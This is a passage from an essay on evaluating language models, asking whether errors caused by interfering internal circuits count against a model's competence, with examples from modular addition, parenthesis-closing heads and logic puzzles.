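In the experiments with the babies and the chimpanzee, the experimenters removed the suspected obstacle and left the subject intact. Anyone who blames an error on an obstacle is predicting that the error will disappear when the obstacle is removed, and that prediction can be wrong.

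### Interference as an excuse for errors

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under fair testing conditions. Their definition doesn't mention knowledge, which might presuppose a human mind. They argue that researchers readily take a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, but would look for other causes if a person failed.

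They call such causes *auxiliary factors* and describe three kinds. One is an extra demand in the test. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English tests both its grammar and its ability to answer questions about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" avoids this demand and often gives better results.

A limit on computation can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and it had to say whether the glow sticks or the jars were too big. It favoured "jars" with few repetitions and the right answer, "glow sticks", with more.

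The remaining kind is *mechanistic interference*, in which a network has learned a mechanism for solving a problem but a "conceptually distinct" process disrupts it. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who knows the words on a vocabulary test in one language but does badly because words from the other get in the way.

Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. A system is competent at a task if it has the computational capacity to meet the task's standard under fair conditions.
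2. The network contains a mechanism that would meet that standard if nothing interfered.
3. A distinct process caused the error.
4. That process is no part of the competence.
5. The error therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the competence.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the network is competent. Errors also still matter, because an error can be evidence that a model lacks an exact method without proving it. Suppose a model is equally likely to have an exact method or to lack one. It would get 5% of problems wrong because of interference if it had the method, and 50% wrong if it didn't. After a single error, the probability that the model has the method falls from 50% to about 9%. To set the error aside, we need separate evidence that interference caused it.

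### Does the circuit's ability belong to the network?

A circuit that would pass a test on its own doesn't obviously make the network competent, because the test measures only the whole network's output. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members leave notes on a shared table and must return one verdict. If one juror works out what happened and the others outvote her, she understands the case, but it would be odd to say that the jury does.

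Chomsky's own account gives this objection some support. He attributes competence to the speaker and treats a grammar as only one component of a full model of how people use language.

The best reply is that we often credit people with abilities because of something inside them that isn't affecting their behaviour at the time. Someone who can't recall a name now but recalls it an hour later knew it all along. This reply depends on the memory affecting what she says on other occasions. To count as competence, a circuit should likewise control the network's output on at least some inputs, or in some circumstances that don't require altering the network.

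CodeLlama plausibly meets this condition for closing parentheses, because it usually gets even four parentheses right and has a head that distinguishes all the cases. GPT-2 XL doesn't meet it, at least on the prompts tested, because it never got three or four right.

Researchers also have to decide which system they are testing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ability missing from a bare model may appear in a larger system built around it. For example, models that failed to cooperate in the card game Hanabi played reasonably well with added reasoning and checking steps. By the same logic, a model with ten strengthened heads is a different system from the model as trained. When Garcia used a probe to read the count from Qwen3-8B, the system that counted correctly was the model plus the probe.

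### What makes the interfering process separate?

The bilingual child learned each language for its own purpose, but a network trained on one task develops its exact and approximate circuits under the same loss. Nothing in training therefore marks one circuit as the competence and the other as interference.

Millière and Rathkopf offer a test for auxiliary task demands that we can also apply to interference. A demand is auxiliary if the cause of the failure lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. Memorised sums fail this test because they explain a network's early success on its training questions. Many of the unreliable parenthesis heads probably fail it too, because the network usually produces the right token by combining many imperfect components that each favour it slightly.

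Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that interference only shows that a model's competence is fragile. They answer that the competent circuit is separable from the interfering process, so researchers can isolate its function. But a separable circuit can still have fragile control of the output. Separation also isn't always possible. In the networks Singh and colleagues studied, in-context learning shared a layer with a competing strategy. Zhang and colleagues found that heads outside a correct circuit in GPT-2 caused errors by changing what the circuit computed.

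A stronger reply is that an exact circuit would also be right on inputs that never occurred in training, while memorised answers would not. This is a principled reason to treat the two processes differently, even if they were learned together.

However, researchers have to describe each process by what it computes, and use that description to predict which inputs will cause errors. If they define interference as whatever pushed towards the wrong answer, they could credit a model with an ability it lacks. Suppose a model has four heads, and each always promotes a different number of closing parentheses, from one to four. On every prompt, one head is right and we could call the other three interference, but no part of this model can count parentheses.

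Interference is also a better excuse for failure when the interfering process serves a different function. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a 2016 paper on cognition, gives an extreme case in which something blocks a person's view of a page. Failing to read that page doesn't show that the person can't read, because the obstruction has nothing to do with reading.

The way models handle logic puzzles may be the closest parallel to the bilingual child. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Kim, Valentino and colleagues, who found a circuit that evaluates whether an argument is valid from its form alone. Other mechanisms respond to whether the argument's statements are believable. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits.

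| Case | Interfering process | What else the process is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual child | Words from the other language | Speaking that language |
| Judging whether an argument is valid | Associations with its content | Probably judging whether statements are true |
| Modular addition before grokking | Memorised answers | Answering the training questions |
| Closing parentheses | Unreliable heads | Often supporting the right token |

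*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) compares how language models process questions with and without a tempting wrong answer. The models' preferences from layer to layer generally showed more interference when there was a tempting answer. This suggests that answers compete inside the models, but it doesn't show that an exact mechanism produces the right one. One measure also tended to be higher in mid-sized models whether or not the wrong answer was tempting.

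### Are the conditions too generous?

In an earlier version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) defined competence as the capacity to meet a standard under "ideal conditions". If ideal conditions may include removing everything that produces errors, almost any large network is competent at almost anything.

Ramanujan and colleagues found in 2020 that a large image-recognition network with random, untrained weights contains a subnetwork that classifies photographs about as well as a smaller trained network. It would be absurd to say that the untrained network can recognise photographs but its other connections interfere. Even a network with 100 connections has about 10³⁰ possible subnetworks, so a search through a large network can find a good one by chance.

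The 2026 version replaces "ideal" with "fair", and a note rules out success by luck, as when a test's right answers happen to be common tokens. The note also says that conditions are fair when auxiliary factors don't obstruct the mechanisms behind the competence. This definition is circular. A factor is auxiliary only if it isn't part of the competence, so we would have to know what the competence is before we could tell whether the test was fair.

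The best reply to the example of the untrained network is that the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves by using labelled photographs to choose which connections to keep. An exact circuit in a trained network is different because training produced it, and it pushes the output towards the right answer before anyone intervenes.

A rough check compares the information an intervention could supply with the information the task requires. Choosing ten of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads takes about 80 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Listing the right answers for the four parenthesis sub-tasks takes only 8 bits, so the choice of heads could in principle encode all of them. The 80 bits are an upper limit, since Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by a fixed rule instead of searching through every combination.

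Modular addition does much better on this check. Choosing five of the 56 possible frequencies takes about 22 bits. Restricted loss also uses the fact that pairs with the same sum have the same answer, but the network must still supply an answer for each of the 113 sums. Listing those answers takes about 770 bits, far more than the choice of frequencies could provide.

Psychologists also tend to change the test rather than the subject. For example, they gave the babies something to look at. Giving a model clearer instructions or more time similarly changes the test, while deleting or strengthening its parts alters the model itself. Altering the model can show what a part does, but it is weaker evidence of what the intact network can do.

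### The two examples from modular addition

Millière and Rathkopf take both their examples of interference from modular addition. The first is grokking, where they say memorised answers can hold back a network that has already formed a general circuit. Experiments by Nanda and colleagues support only part of this. Memorised answers did partly mask the circuit, but the circuit was also still getting stronger when test accuracy jumped.

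The interference ended, and the network's accuracy rose, only after thousands more training steps. This also weakens the comparison with a competent person who has a bad day. If an anxious student fails a test and passes after another month of study, we can't attribute the first failure to anxiety alone.

Millière and Rathkopf's second example cites Zhong and colleagues. They suggest that a network might contain both a general algorithm and a more heuristic one, and that the heuristic "could" make the network less accurate. Zhong and colleagues found several circuits working in parallel, but those circuits mostly corrected one another's errors.

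These circuits could still interfere with each other, since the accompanying pizzas count against the right answer on some inputs. This caused no errors in Model A, and Zhong and colleagues did not observe any harm from the lesser algorithm.

The graph networks of Ye and colleagues fit the description better. They contained both the matrix-power circuit and the degree shortcut, and networks trained to rely less on the shortcut succeeded on graphs where others had failed. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had removed the shortcut from a failing network and the errors had disappeared.

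### The charge of a double standard

In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière asks whether it is fair to ignore people's mistakes when judging their competence but count a model's mistakes against it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related bias *anthropofabulation*, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated view of human competence.

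Some comparisons between people and language models have clearly been unfair. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences. Since the models themselves hadn't changed, this is good evidence that the earlier result had underestimated them.

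Millière accepts that unequal test conditions are not quite what linguists mean by the gap between competence and performance, but he thinks competing circuits may be a closer match. He also suggests two ways to treat models and people consistently. If interference limits how models express their competence, it may be reasonable to discount some of their errors, as we do for people. If the gap is smaller in people than many linguists assume, we should count human errors too.

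Judging models and people by the same standard doesn't excuse every error a model makes. We overlook it when an English speaker says "I swimmed yesterday" because the same person usually says "swam". We wouldn't overlook it in someone who never used the right form, even when given time and a second chance. Similarly, we might discount CodeLlama's occasional mistakes with four parentheses, but not GPT-2 XL's failure on every prompt. Only a different test justifies crediting babies with knowing that things fall, and GPT-2 XL would need to pass a similar test with its heads unchanged.

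### Depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann replace the yes-or-no question about competence with several questions about the network's mechanisms. On their view, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from *sound circuitry*, mechanisms that reliably track the structure of the task. These mechanisms must be present, active, correctly applied to the case, and in control of the output.

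They then distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably the circuitry is applied correctly and controls the output. An exact circuit that is overridden has depth but lacks hold. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers needs to know both, while someone repairing the model may be more interested in the depth it already has.

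This account also covers errors that involve no interference. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan, and its accuracy fell sharply when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it had not learned the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from the model's activations and traced the errors to a mechanism that marked the taxi's position on the map too weakly. The model had applied the map wrongly, without any rival method overriding it.

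Queloz and Beckmann also warn against assuming that a simple rule can't be part of a sound method. For example, Claude can't add 36 and 59 without its rough estimate of the sum. This makes it harder to separate the competence from everything that sometimes leads to errors, because an unreliable rule may be an essential part of the competence.

Competence at one task also doesn't guarantee competence at a closely related one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme when Mancoridis and colleagues asked it to. It then paired "out" with "soft" as a rhyme in a poem, but afterwards correctly classified the two words as not rhyming. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann think it may be partial understanding, spread over separate mechanisms, but they accept that one can't tell from the model's answers whether a circuit for writing rhymes was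 missing or overridden.

The main weakness of this account is that depth concerns what circuitry would do if it were in control, which seems to let the untrained network count as competent after all. Queloz and Beckmann try to prevent this by requiring that the circuitry match the task's structure "non-accidentally". That is the right requirement, but they don't say exactly how to test it experimentally.

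### Evidence that would justify the claim

Van Duijn and colleagues consider an ability well supported when a model's behaviour stays correct as the test is changed and both probes and interventions confirm the ability. When a competence is overridden, the behaviour is wrong by definition, so the evidence from probes and interventions has to be stronger than usual.

| Evidence | Alternative explanation it helps rule out |
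|---|---|
| The circuit computes the right answer in the unmodified network, on problems the network gets wrong | The circuit is a backup that works only after damage |
| It is also right on new kinds of problem, chosen after the researchers have identified it | The circuit follows a rule that fits only the original examples |
| It controls the output on some other problems, or under a fairer test | The circuit plays no part in the network's normal behaviour |
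| A description of the interfering process predicts which problems will go wrong | "Interference" is just a name for whatever was wrong |
| Weakening that process restores the right answers, and strengthening it produces the predicted errors | The error has another cause |
| The same method finds no such circuit in an untrained network | The researchers' search supplied the ability |

The test on new kinds of problem is especially important because an approximate circuit can be right on every problem researchers used to find it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that heuristics don't explain success that would continue if the task changed in many ways. Its example is BERT, an older language model that tended to infer a sentence from any other that contained all its words. That rule gives a correct inference from "the doctor and the lawyer slept" to "the lawyer slept",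 but an incorrect one from "the doctor saw the lawyer" to "the lawyer saw the doctor".

Any claim about overridden competence should also include the range of problems it covers. A circuit that counts correctly up to ten can justify the claim that a model is competent at counting short lists, but not that it is competent at counting in general, even if another process causes all the model's errors on short lists.
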